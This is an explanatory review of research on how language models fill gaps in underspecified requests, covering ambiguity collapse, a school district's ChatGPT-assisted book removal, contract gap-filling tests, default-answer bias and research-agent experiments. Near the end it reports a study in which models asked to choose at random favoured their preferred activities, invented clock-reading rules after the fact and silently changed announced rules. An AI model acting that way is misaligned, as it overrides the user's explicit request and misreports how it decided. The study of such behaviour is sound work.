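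Gregor Betz replied to the inevitability arguments by saying that a scientist could choose by rolling a die, much like the coin flip for the scholarship. P. D. Magnus objected that she would still need practical reasons for using the die, like a person who flips a coin between two restaurants to save time. Ward finds that the die keeps values out of the scientist's motives for picking a particular option, but does not change the effects of the choice or justify the result.

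These distinctions help separate harmless gaps from moral and political ones. A user who asks for a letter with today's date rarely cares whether it reads "7 October" or "October 7". If she writes "Book my flight for 3/4", a wrong guess could be expensive, but she knows whether she meant 3 April or 4 March, and nobody's values favour one reading. In the scholarship example, whether to favour merit or need is itself a moral question. Some moral and political gaps look as trivial as a date format. A user who wants a map label for the islands east of southern Argentina may not have thought about the name, but "Falklands" and "Malvinas" reflect rival claims to the territory.

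### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (March 2026), Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour examine value judgements that enter through the meaning of a word. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion or procedure by which people would normally settle the meaning. The definition covers vague words and words with several distinct meanings, but not words with one clearly correct sense in context, such as "bank" in a question about fishing from a river. The researchers accept that models often have to pick one reading to be useful, and object only when this leads to one of nine harms, which they sort into three levels.

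When a model fills the gap, people stop doing some of the thinking themselves. Before one set of rankings came to dominate, applicants to American law schools worked out what "best" meant to them by reading about the schools and visiting campuses. A ranking lets them skip this, and so could a model that names the best school. Students may also get less practice at interpretation. In a demonstration of a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot, the model answered in Gatsby's voice and gave the green light in *The Great Gatsby* a single, settled meaning. The power to define a contested word can also pass from courts or other public bodies to the company that built the model.

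The output level concerns the answer itself. A user who asks what "privacy" means may hear only about control over personal information and not about freedom from surveillance. The model may also give a borderline case a firm label without telling the user that it is borderline. Normative smuggling, discussed below, belongs to this level too.

Ecosystem-level effects arise when many people rely on such answers. If social scientists publish a dataset in which a model has labelled posts as "toxic", later researchers may treat the model's interpretation of the word as correct. Other meanings of a word may fall out of use if every model interprets it the same way. When models give different users different interpretations, those users may misunderstand each other. A precise definition can also break up a coalition that agreed on a slogan only because the slogan was vague.

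Gur-Arieh and colleagues see possible harm both when models agree and when they disagree, so counting how often models agree can't test their theory. They discuss an experiment in which several models applied written rules from the AI developer Anthropic to the same scenarios. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit. The experimenters proposed tightening the rules or the way models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people would disagree too, and that agreement among the models would only have hidden the choice of what counts as a benefit. Their main concern is that nobody makes that choice openly, where others could challenge it.

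### Normative smuggling and the "qualified" candidate

In normative smuggling, the model replaces the user's reasons with its own criterion and presents the result as neutral or inevitable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this presentation to what the philosopher Rowan Bell calls "descriptive masquerade", in which a word that seems only to describe also evaluates. "Obese", for example, carries judgements about discipline and responsibility.

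A model can hide its criterion without replacing the user's, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a model names student A because of A's grades, without saying so, and the clerk's fund does reward grades. The model has hidden its criterion but has not replaced hers. If the model instead writes "Going by grades alone, A" to a clerk at a hardship fund, it has used the wrong criterion, but she can see that and correct it. She is likely to pay the wrong student only if the criterion is both wrong and hidden. A user with no settled view is harder to fit into this scheme because she has no criterion to replace, though she may lose the chance to form one.

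The main example in "Underdetermined Requests" is a hiring manager who gives a model a stack of CVs and asks which candidate is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or the ability to work with the existing team. The manager would normally decide which qualities matter most for the job, perhaps with colleagues, before reading any applications. The model may instead rely on whatever features of a CV it associates with good candidates, then name one person as though the answer were a fact. If it favoured unbroken employment, for instance, it could rank a parent who took three years off below an equally skilled applicant. A manager who would have ignored the break might never learn that it affected the ranking.

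This manager is hypothetical. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also mention real products, sold as "AI recruiters", that invite employers to ask for "strong culture fit" or "top talent" and return shortlists with scores. They did not test which criteria the products apply. A score may make the criterion even harder to notice than a name does, because 87 out of 100 looks like a measurement.

### Is a trampoline landscaping?

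*Snell*, an American insurance dispute, depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to look for the word's ordinary meaning. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model replied to one prompt that the installation "can be considered part of landscaping" and gave the opposite answer to other prompts. The two answers may not conflict, because landscaping can mean improving how land looks, maintaining its natural features, or changing the environment more generally, and a trampoline sunk into a lawn fits the third meaning better than the second.

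The missing criterion was a rule for deciding which meaning governs an insurance contract. A judge would normally supply it by comparing definitions and weighing public policy. Many courts, for example, read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. The judge also gives reasons in public, so that the losing side can appeal and later courts can explain why the ruling doesn't apply to a case with different facts.

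Supporters of using language models this way argue that a model can capture how most people use a word better than a judge with a dictionary can, and that it gives judges less room to pick a convenient definition. Most critics question whether the models are reliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that even a perfectly reliable model would not be enough, because a word may have no single ordinary meaning. Such a model could still help if it reported the disagreement. A judge could learn, for example, that 60 of 100 speakers would call the trampoline landscaping, but she would still have to decide whether a majority of that size settles what the contract covers.

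### The school library in Mason City

In May 2023 the governor of Iowa signed a law that bars school libraries from holding any material with descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in Mason City, merged several lists of commonly challenged books, removed titles that people had challenged for reasons other than sexual content, and kept those in the district's libraries. She and her colleagues then asked ChatGPT whether each book contained a description of a sex act. Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, reports that they asked about roughly 50 books, and that the model answered yes for 19. (Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the district screened its entire catalogue, which is incorrect.)

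Exman later wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT followed every yes with a "but" about the scene's literary value or context. The law had no exception for either. Staff checked the 19 books against review websites, read several of them, and put three back because ChatGPT had been wrong about their contents. The other 16, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, stayed off the shelves.

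Iowa law limits the term "sex act" to six listed kinds of act, but the district's question, as reported, left this definition out. A federal appeals court pointed to the definition in April 2026 when it found the restrictions "neither amorphous nor unreasonable", according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books with "Descriptions or Visual Depictions of a Sex Act"* (2026).

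The word "description" was a bigger problem. A novel may mention a rape in half a sentence or narrate it over two pages, and the question did not say how much detail makes a description. The state's education department would normally have set that threshold, but Exman says it gave districts no guidance when they needed it. Iowa Public Radio (2023) reported that by November 2023 the department had proposed rules allowing a book that mentions a sex act without describing it. The rules did not come before the State Board of Education for adoption until February 2025, according to Iowa State Board of Education's *Rules* (2025). In the summer of 2023, ChatGPT applied whatever threshold it had, and staff reviewed the books it flagged.

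The case is only partly an example of normative smuggling. Exman told Popular Science (*School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*, 2023) that the sex-act test was "more objective" than the law's other requirement, that books be age-appropriate. She may therefore have taken each yes as a finding of fact, when it also depended on a threshold that nobody had chosen. But the model did mention a competing criterion, literary value, which the district felt legally obliged to disregard. The Intercept (2023) argued on similar grounds that Republican politicians, not AI, had banned the books. The three mistaken flags were also factual errors rather than value judgements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the case mainly to illustrate how a yes-or-no answer hides borderline cases, such as the Bible.

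None of the three cases shows how often such cases occur. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual, and chose examples to illustrate a taxonomy. The Mason City case attracted attention partly because it was unusual. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that it was the first time a district had relied on AI to decide which books to remove. Examples chosen for their harms also leave out harmless exchanges, such as a manager asking for the most qualified candidate and getting a list of possible criteria. The cases do show that a model can supply a missing criterion in a real institution, and they make it plausible that this could lead to harm.

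### People settle terms too

School boards, judges and managers also fill gaps with criteria they never state. Exman writes that administrators in some other Iowa districts, instead of using ChatGPT, told teachers to remove any book they had not read or could not fully remember. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over the removals alleges that the state told districts to err on the side of removal. If so, officials made the kind of judgement Rudner described, about which mistake would be worse.

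Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that models differ from people in three ways. First, a manager's idea of "qualified" affects one firm, while a tendency in a popular model can affect every firm that consults it. Second, people may accept a model's polished reply as the answer but treat a colleague's view as open to discussion. Third, institutions usually have procedures with named decision-makers, recorded reasons and a right of appeal, and a model's reply comes with none of these.

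This answer is weaker when the user can ask again. Someone choosing a city for herself who reads "Bengaluru" can reply that she cares most about rent, and get a new recommendation in seconds. But she has to realise that the model gave rent little weight, and she has no reason to suspect this when the criterion is hidden. The proposed interfaces that show several readings side by side would help with this. Her follow-up also changes only her own answer, so the objection about scale remains.

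Rewording a question can change a model's answer without settling which answer is right. A reporter for Popular Science asked ChatGPT whether the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", and it said only four did. The district had asked a different question, so the results are not directly comparable. But ChatGPT also gave conflicting answers about *The Kite Runner*, saying in one reply that the novel had little or no explicit sexual content and in another that it described a sexual assault. Such conflicts can alert a user that her question left a threshold undefined, but they also let her keep whichever answer she prefers.

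An appeal takes a decision to someone else. *State board rejects appeal that sought to pull 'Gender Queer'*, from News From The States, reports that the West Des Moines school board voted to keep the memoir *Gender Queer* in a school library after a resident complained, and that the state board later declined to review that decision. Mason City also had a committee to reconsider challenged books, but Pendharkar reports that the superintendent thought the district could still break the law by keeping a book on the committee's advice. The lack of an appeal there had more to do with the law and the district's choices than with ChatGPT.

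Asking again does little for people affected by the answer to someone else's question. A rejected applicant does not see the manager's prompt, and a policyholder can challenge a judge's query only if the judge discloses it. EPIC's *AI Harm Report* asks whether authors and communities harmed by a wrong list of books are supposed to argue with a computer. In Mason City, they could at least argue with the district. *Friday Night Lights*, one of the three wrongly flagged books, went back on the shelf because Exman reread it.

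## Experiments on what models fill in

The Mason City case shows that a model can supply a missing threshold, but not how often a model's guess matches what the user wanted. To measure that, an experimenter needs requests whose missing detail somebody knows. The usual method is to take a complete request, remove a detail, give the model the rest, and mark the answer against the complete version. Wen and colleagues, who tested research agents this way, define the effect of a removal as

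Δ = average of [S(answer to the shortened request) − S(answer to the complete request)]

where S scores how well an answer serves the complete request. Suppose a user wants hotels in Lisbon for under €100 a night, and the experimenter deletes the price limit. A list of €300 hotels then scores badly, though it is a fair answer to the words the model saw. If Δ is close to zero, either the model's default matched the deleted detail or the detail hardly affected the score. A large drop shows that the default did not match. It does not show that a better reader could have guessed the detail.

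### Requirements that most people share

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the prompts that developers write for products, where one set of instructions has to work for many users. Their three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they listed requirements that a good answer should meet. They took some from published prompts, and had GPT-4o propose others by imagining how answers could go wrong and by reading the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers dropped duplicates and overly specific items, then three people picked the requirements they thought important, which left 20 per task, such as warning travellers about the weather. A script or a second model checked every answer against every requirement, and these checks agreed with human judgement in 95.6% of a sample.

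Each prompt included 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection to compare how often answers met the same requirement when the prompt included it and when it did not. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. In 41.1% of cases, though, at least 98% of the answers met the unstated requirement.

Models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as the weather warning. Yang and colleagues suggest that format preferences are so widely shared that developers have trained them into the models. Their selection method also favours guessable requirements, since they wanted ones that many developers would share and kept only those their annotators endorsed. It would have excluded, for example, a company's ban on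 the word "cheap" in its product descriptions, which no model would guess.

Models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. When the researchers replaced a model with another version from the same family, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to meet an unstated requirement that they be easy to skim. When other parts of the prompt changed, results for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as results for stated ones. A developer who leaves storm warnings out of the prompt because the product already gave them in testing may lose them in the next update.

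Such a loss is hard to spot by reading a few answers. If a requirement matters for 20% of inputs and the model violates it in half of those, any one answer has a 10% chance of showing the violation. The developer must read about 29 answers (log(0.05)/log(0.9)) to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. She also can't simply state every requirement, because models follow each one less reliably when the prompt contains many. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 in the prompt the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

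### Hidden clauses in contracts

The strongest evidence that a reader can recover missing details comes from contract law. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took three real contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. In one dispute, a musician cancels a show after a fall, and the agency that booked it still wants its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the money unless its own gross negligence had prevented the show. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The contracts came from a paywalled court archive, so they were probably not in the models' training data.

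The 465 lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, a little over twice the chance rate. The 48 lawyers and judges reached 59%. Six language models, each run 20 times, averaged 88.3%, with scores ranging from 70% to Claude Opus 4.6's 100%. A follow-up question tested a finer point of the same clause, such as when the agency would lose its commission. The models got both questions right 54% of the time and people about 26%. Guessing at random would give 6.25%.

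Part of this success came from knowing what such contracts usually say. When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract and gave only its title and the dispute, the models still scored 68%. That was 43 points above chance, about two-thirds of their 63-point margin with the full text. Without the text, accuracy fell almost to chance on the musician's contract but did not fall at all on the other two.

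The researchers also rewrote the contracts to favour the opposite party, and accuracy fell to 60%. This figure is harder to interpret. The article treats it as an estimate of how well models do on unusual deals, but in *Contract MadLibs*, a blog post about the study, Hoffman attributes the drop to the models changing their predictions to incorrect ones. If 60% is the share of answers that still matched the original clause, it measures how often the models kept their first answer rather than how well they read the new text. Either way, the drop shows that the models were somewhat sensitive to the text.

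In a larger test, the models recovered 87% of the hidden clauses in 119 further commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026. The rate was 98% for promissory notes, which follow templates, and 61% for individually negotiated indemnification terms. The models were right 93.6% of the time when a clause matched the usual market or legal default, and 59.8% of the time when it didn't, which is still well above chance. Another model judged which clauses matched the default, and Arbel and Hoffman call the result suggestive. The overall rate and these last two rates imply that only about 18% of the clauses departed from the default. If half had, the same success rates would give an overall figure of about 77%.

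Experience can mislead people in the same way. In one of the three original disputes, a manufacturer had made 110,000 extra bottles because the buyer forecast a need for them, and the hidden clause required the buyer to pay for them. Only 37.5% of the lawyers got this right, compared with 61.6% of lay readers. Hoffman reports that the lawyers who got it wrong tended to assume that buyers owe money only for signed purchase orders, which they took to be the industry norm. The models did about as well as lay readers on this question, but in all 84 runs where they answered it correctly, they chose a wrong price in the follow-up question, nearly always the one printed in the first section of the contract.

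These results are compatible with the 41.1% that Yang and colleagues found, because picking the right outcome from four is a different task from satisfying an unstated wish in at least 98 out of 100 open-ended answers. Missing contract terms are also easier to guess, because lawyers draft the clauses to fit together and a written clause leaves traces elsewhere. Another section of the musician's contract, for example, provided that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. A term that the parties never discussed might leave fewer traces. Wyatt et al. (2025), in *What am I missing here?*, removed sentences from stories, recipes and encyclopaedia articles. They found that three older commercial models were poor at restoring the missing sentence where the text was loosely structured, though writing a sentence is harder than recognising an outcome.

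### Whom the default answer suits

A chat request rarely comes with a surrounding document, so the model has to rely more on its assumptions about what is normal. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied which users the resulting answers suit. They reversed the usual method by adding details to vague requests from five popular test sets. Each detail was a follow-up question with an answer. For "Is coffee good for you?", the question might be whether the user has high blood pressure, and the answer yes. Three models wrote the questions and possible answers, and human checkers judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

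The researchers then asked people and other models to judge pairs of responses under three conditions: nobody saw the added details, only the judges saw them, or both the judges and the competing models saw them. Each cell below gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first and second model in the pair, and the rest were ties.

| Pair | Judges | Nobody sees details | Only judges see details | Judges and models see details |
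|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | **53–33** |
| | Models | 39–53 | **54–46** | **68–32** |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | **49–34** |
| | Models | 55–39 | **47–53** | 64–36 |

Bold marks a clear reversal of the ranking in the first condition. Human judges reversed a ranking only when the models also saw the details and wrote new responses. That shows that one model adapted better to a known user, not that people misjudge answers to vague requests. When only the judges saw the details, people kept all three rankings, while the model judges reversed two and broke a near tie. People judged only 100 requests per pair, so Gemini's lead in the first row is fewer than ten requests.

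The details did help judges agree with one another. When only the judges saw them, the share of human judgements that matched the majority rose by 3 to 5 points, although none of these increases was statistically significant on its own. For model judges, the share rose by 8 to 11 points. When the competing models saw the details too, human agreement about Claude and Llama rose by about 9 points, which was significant. Judges who lacked the details more often justified their choice by style, tone or length, which they could assess without knowing, for example, whether the person asking about coffee had high blood pressure.

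Malaviya and colleagues tested which users the default answers suited. For each of several attributes, such as age, income, cultural background and expertise, they selected up to 1,000 requests where the attribute mattered but the wording did not reveal it. GPT-4o answered without any information about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated the same answer from 1 to 5 for each kind of user. For age, these were a child, a teenager, a young adult, a middle-aged adult and a senior. The average ratings were higher for Western cultural contexts, for middle and high incomes, and for young and middle-aged adults. The answers also suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts.

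The researchers describe this as a possible bias towards "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) users. People rated the answers to 75 of the requests, and the correlation between their ratings and Gemini's was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. With only 25 requests per attribute, the low correlation for income gives little support to the finding about wealth. The rater is also a language model and may rely on stereotypes of what poor or non-Western users need. Malaviya and colleagues say the conclusion needs stronger agreement between human and model judges. The test also covered the default answers of only one model, from 2024.

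Even strong evidence that a model favors certain assumptions would not prove that those assumptions are bad. If most people who ask for a pie recipe have an ordinary oven and no allergies, a recipe for them suits more users than any other single recipe would. But the assumptions fail the same people each time. A user with a small budget may get unsuitable answers on travel, food and housing and have to correct each one, while a user whose situation is close to the default may never learn that the answers rested on assumptions.

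### Sound citations for the wrong question

A wrong guess is harder to notice in a long report than in a recipe. Wen and colleagues tested this using the types of omission they had found when researchers rephrased their questions. They had GPT-5.4 mini edit complete questions by removing the scope, removing the stated preferences, replacing technical terms with vaguer ones, or making all three changes. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand. Another model, asked to distinguish the machine-made versions from the researchers' own first attempts, was right 54% to 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

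Three research agents answered both versions: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, which are fairly small models trained for this kind of work, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each report against the needs expressed in the complete question. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from ResearchQA, the largest of the three question sets.

| Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Vaguer terms | All three |
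|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

On the other two question sets, removing everything lowered scores by 26% to 53%. Missing scope and vaguer terms each lowered scores significantly in seven of nine comparisons, and missing preferences did so in four of nine. Wen and colleagues conclude that users should give priority to scope and terminology, but this may underrate preferences. Only 27 of the ResearchQA questions contained any, and when marking is mostly based on whether a report covers certain findings, a report loses few points for failing to rank them by cost as the user wanted.

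Removing all three kinds of detail from the question did not significantly change how often the agents' cited documents supported the claims attached to them. The share went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. The test excluded Tongyi DeepResearch, which does not cite its sources, and claims without a citation. Even for complete questions, about half of DR Tulu's citations did not support their claims. Still, a reader who checks a report's references would find few signs that the agent had answered a different question.

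One question was about tranexamic acid, a drug that patients inhale to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Other changes did not lower the score. Reports on a treatment for moderate-to-severe eczema scored 1.0 whether or not the question gave the severity, because the research on that treatment concerns such patients anyway. In a third question, "a base" replaced sodium hydroxide and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced zeolite. The agent still discussed both substances, and its score rose.

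The agents' searches suggest how the reports drifted. The researchers traced each word of a search query to the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already retrieved. They attributed any remaining words to the model's training, though this process of elimination can't show that a particular word came from there. When scope or terms were missing, fewer words came from the question and, in most comparisons, more had no visible source. When all three kinds of detail were missing, the agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often, narrowed their searches less, and found more new documents, but the extra searching didn't reveal which question the user had in mind. The agents did not borrow more words from those documents for later searches.

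In most runs, the agent showed no sign of recognising that details were missing. When all three kinds of detail were missing, this happened in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and question set. Agents that did recognise the gap usually stated an assumption and continued. GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in at most 18% of runs, and the other two agents almost never did.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents decided when to state assumptions. An agent is more likely to notice that "a fungus" is vague than that "moderate-to-severe" is missing, and vaguer questions produce worse answers whether or not the agent states an assumption. The result therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse.

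An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 80 questions have a mild gap, which lowers a report's score by 10 points, and 20 have a severe gap, which lowers it by 50. Stating an assumption reduces the loss from a severe gap to 45 points and makes no difference to a mild one. If the agent states an assumption for 15 of the questions with severe gaps and 5 of those with mild gaps, those 20 reports lose 36 points on average, and the other 80 lose 12.5. The reports that state an assumption lose almost three times as much as the others, even though stating one improves 15 of the 20 and harms none.

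A fair test would have the same agent answer the same shortened question twice, once with instructions to state its assumption and once without. It would also need a user who can correct the assumption, because scoring only the first report misses the benefit of that correction.

### When repeated answers agree

One way to detect missing details in a request is to give it to the model several times. The answers should vary if the request is vague and stay the same if it is clear. Several programming tools rely on this idea. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested it on short Python exercises and competition problems that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

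Richter and Papadakis ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs, because programs that look different can do the same thing. If all the programs fall into one group, the model has settled on a single reading, which they call semantic collapse. Collapse does harm only if the reading is not the intended one. In one exercise, the task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number.

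Three models, given ten attempts per task, settled on one reading for 50% to 73% of the rewritten exercises in MBPP, a set of beginner programming problems. In 23% to 55% of the exercises, they settled on a reading that failed the tests, compared with 10% to 11% for the original wording. A reading that fails the tests differs from what the exercise's author intended, but it may still be reasonable. In the mixed-list exercise, the largest number is at least as natural a reading as the largest whole number, which makes the models' agreement more understandable but does not help a user who wanted whole numbers.

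The results were different for the competition problems in LiveCodeBench. The models settled on a wrong program about as often with the original wording as with the rewritten one, in up to a third of tasks. These problems include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for a vague description. They are also hard, so a model may understand the task and still repeat the same mistake in solving it. Agreement among its attempts therefore does not show whether it misunderstood the task or failed to solve it correctly.

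Ten matching attempts don't show that a model always reads a request the same way. If the model would choose a second reading 10% of the time, all ten attempts will still agree in about 35% of trials (0.9¹⁰). Richter and Papadakis calculate that about 300 matching attempts would be needed to be 95% confident that any other reading has a chance below 1%. Running 300 attempts on each of the 378 exercises in MBPP would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten attempts each.

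Even unlimited attempts would measure only how the model's answers vary, which shows how strong its default is rather than how fully the request specifies what the user wants. Suppose 60 of every 100 users who request the maximum want the largest number and 40 want the largest whole number. A model that always returns the largest number will be perfectly consistent but give 40 of them an answer they didn't want.

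The mistake also affects tools that ask a question only when the attempts differ. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1 mini and a second model playing the user. On the ambiguous exercises, the questions raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% when the model had the original wording. In 23% of the exercises, the tool delivered a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, it asked about a difference between the model's attempts, so it never raised a reading that was missing from all of them.

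Consulting several models is a weaker check than a user might expect. In the contract study, all six models missed the same five of the 119 clauses, each of which reversed a market or legal default. On two of those clauses, all six gave the same wrong answer, so a user who compared their replies would have seen them agree on a term that the parties had rejected.

### When a gap can be inferred

Users who send the same words can want different things, which limits how well any model can guess. The best single answer suits only the largest group of these users, as with the clerks whose funds mostly put need first. A more capable model can get closer to this limit by knowing better what people usually want and by using more of the clues in the request, but it cannot exceed the limit without further information.

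Format requirements are easy to guess because most people want much the same thing. A hidden contract clause can also be easy to guess, even when the parties wanted something unusual, if other clauses point to it, as in the musician's contract. Neither common preferences nor context was enough to identify the species when "a fungus" replaced *Duddingtonia flagrans*, which traps worms, in a question about how temperature affects its trapping nets. No expert could have confidently named the species from the reworded question. DR Tulu's score on it fell from 0.75 to 0.25, mostly because of the lost information rather than poor reading.

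The missed weather warnings are a different kind of failure. A good travel agent who knows the destination and the month would mention the storm season unprompted. The models tested by Yang and colleagues often failed to use information that was in the request or was common knowledge. Newer models may well improve on such cases, but they have much less room to improve on the city question, which gives no clue to how the user weighs the criteria.

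Another problem with guessing from convention is that it works for typical users but fails those with unusual wishes, who therefore have the most to gain from a clarifying question. The model may be equally consistent in both cases, and its citations equally sound, so users can't tell from either whether the guess fits them.

All these experiments score the model against a known answer, whether that is a deleted phrase, a hidden clause or the author's tests. If a scholarship committee has never decided between merit and need, no such answer exists. Arbel and Hoffman accept the same limit for contracts. They write that when the parties saw an issue, disagreed and left it out, there is no shared intention for any reader to recover.

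## Experiments on models' own preferences in open choices

An experimenter can test whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's answers even when there is no right answer to grade them against. She writes two versions of a request that differ only in that detail, collects many answers to each, and compares the two sets. A single answer, such as an estimate that all living giraffes have 35 million spots in total, doesn't show what influenced the model. But if its estimates tend to be higher when a high number sends money to charity than when a low number does, the donation must have influenced some of them.

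In *Value Leakage*, Jan Betley, Johannes Treutlein and six colleagues used this design to look for value leakage, in which a model's own values influence its answer against the user's stated or implied wishes. They count a preference as a value if it reflects a general principle, such as favouring outcomes that are good for the world, without assuming that the model follows it everywhere. Most of the models they tested came from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

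### A random choice between two activities

Choosing Activities is the task closest to an everyday underdetermined request. A group of friends in Los Angeles can't agree on what to do tomorrow, so they give a model two options and ask it to pick one completely at random. The friends have ruled out every criterion and want the model to pick rather than choose, in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, so any influence from the model's own preferences goes against the request.

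The researchers listed 100 activities, all legal for adults in California, ranging from a canyon hike to a bear hunt and a strip club crawl. Each model first rated every activity from 0 to 100, in 20 runs spread over five wordings. In separate conversations, it was then given 10,000 random pairs and asked to pick one activity from each at random. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairs, so a random picker would choose it roughly 100 times. The researchers measured bias as the correlation, across the 100 activities, between a model's average rating of an activity and how often it picked that activity.

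Each model did this without tools, with a clock that gave the time in seconds to six decimal places, and with a tool that flipped a fair coin.

| Model and reasoning setting | No tool | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
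| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

None of the coin-flip figures differs significantly from zero. The correlation of −0.24 is significant and would mean that Claude Opus 4.8 leaned slightly towards activities it had rated lower, but one such result among the table's 15 correlations could be due to chance. At their maximum reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias.

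A correlation measures how closely the picks follow the ratings, but not how far they depart from an even split. If a model's favourite activity won 55% of its pairs, its least favourite won 45%, and the win rates of the others rose linearly with their ratings, the correlation would be 1, even though the friends would hardly notice the bias in any one answer.

GPT-5.5 used the clock in every reply and still favoured activities it had rated highly. A clock reading selects an option only under a rule, and the model often made up the rule after seeing the time. For example, the reading 1780522734.846206 ends in an even digit, but its digits add up to 65, which is odd, so "even means option 1" gives a different winner depending on which number the model checks. A model that can choose between two independent fair rules after seeing the time can get its favourite in three cases out of four, and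 with three rules in seven out of eight.

In one example of this, Claude Opus 4.7 had rated a climb of Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it took an even reading to mean the first option, the climb. In another run, where the same rule would have sent the friends to the nightclub, it used a different rule that again selected the climb. Occasionally, models announced a rule in advance and then changed it without saying so.

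The researchers suggest that one reason for the lower correlations with the coin may be that most people already expect heads to mean the first option and tails the second, which leaves the model less room to choose what each result means. This suggests that an external source of randomness helps only if the rule for interpreting the result is set before the result arrives. A user can set the rule herself by writing, for example, "heads means the hike".

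GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both showed less bias when they reasoned more. This may be because a model can correct an unintended bias only if it reasons for long enough. Writing some reasoning does not seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 4.8 without tools was about as biased in replies with visible reasoning as in replies without it.

### Preference or concern for the user?

A model might favour the hike over the nightclub because it is better for the friends, which would make the bias a kind of unrequested care. To check, the researchers also had each model rate how good each activity was for the user's welfare and reputation. These ratings predicted GPT-5.5's picks almost as well as its preference ratings did, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.82 when it had no tools. The two sets of ratings are highly correlated, so the researchers calculated how well each predicted the picks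 after controlling for the other.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, preference still mattered (0.39) and welfare hardly did (0.03). For GPT-5.5 at its extra-high setting, both mattered (0.49 and 0.40). For Claude Opus 4.8, welfare mattered (0.35), but the effect of preference (0.14) was not significantly different from zero. Some single activities are easier to interpret. For example, models rated a slaughterhouse tour average for welfare but low for preference, and seldom picked it.

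The preference ratings may also partly reflect concern for the user. One of the five wordings asked how much the model would like *the user* to do the activity, while another asked how the model would spend its own free day. The experiment is therefore good evidence that something other than chance determined many of the picks, but weaker evidence of what that was. This uncertainty matters less for the friends than for the theory, because they asked for a random pick, not the healthier option.

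### What the models disclosed

The models in these experiments usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies often show users only a summary of it, and the researchers mostly had to work from these summaries. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the texts into three groups, based on whether the text attributed the pick to a preference, noted that a language model can't be perfectly random, or presented the pick as random. The researchers included the few texts that gave no basis for the pick in the last group.

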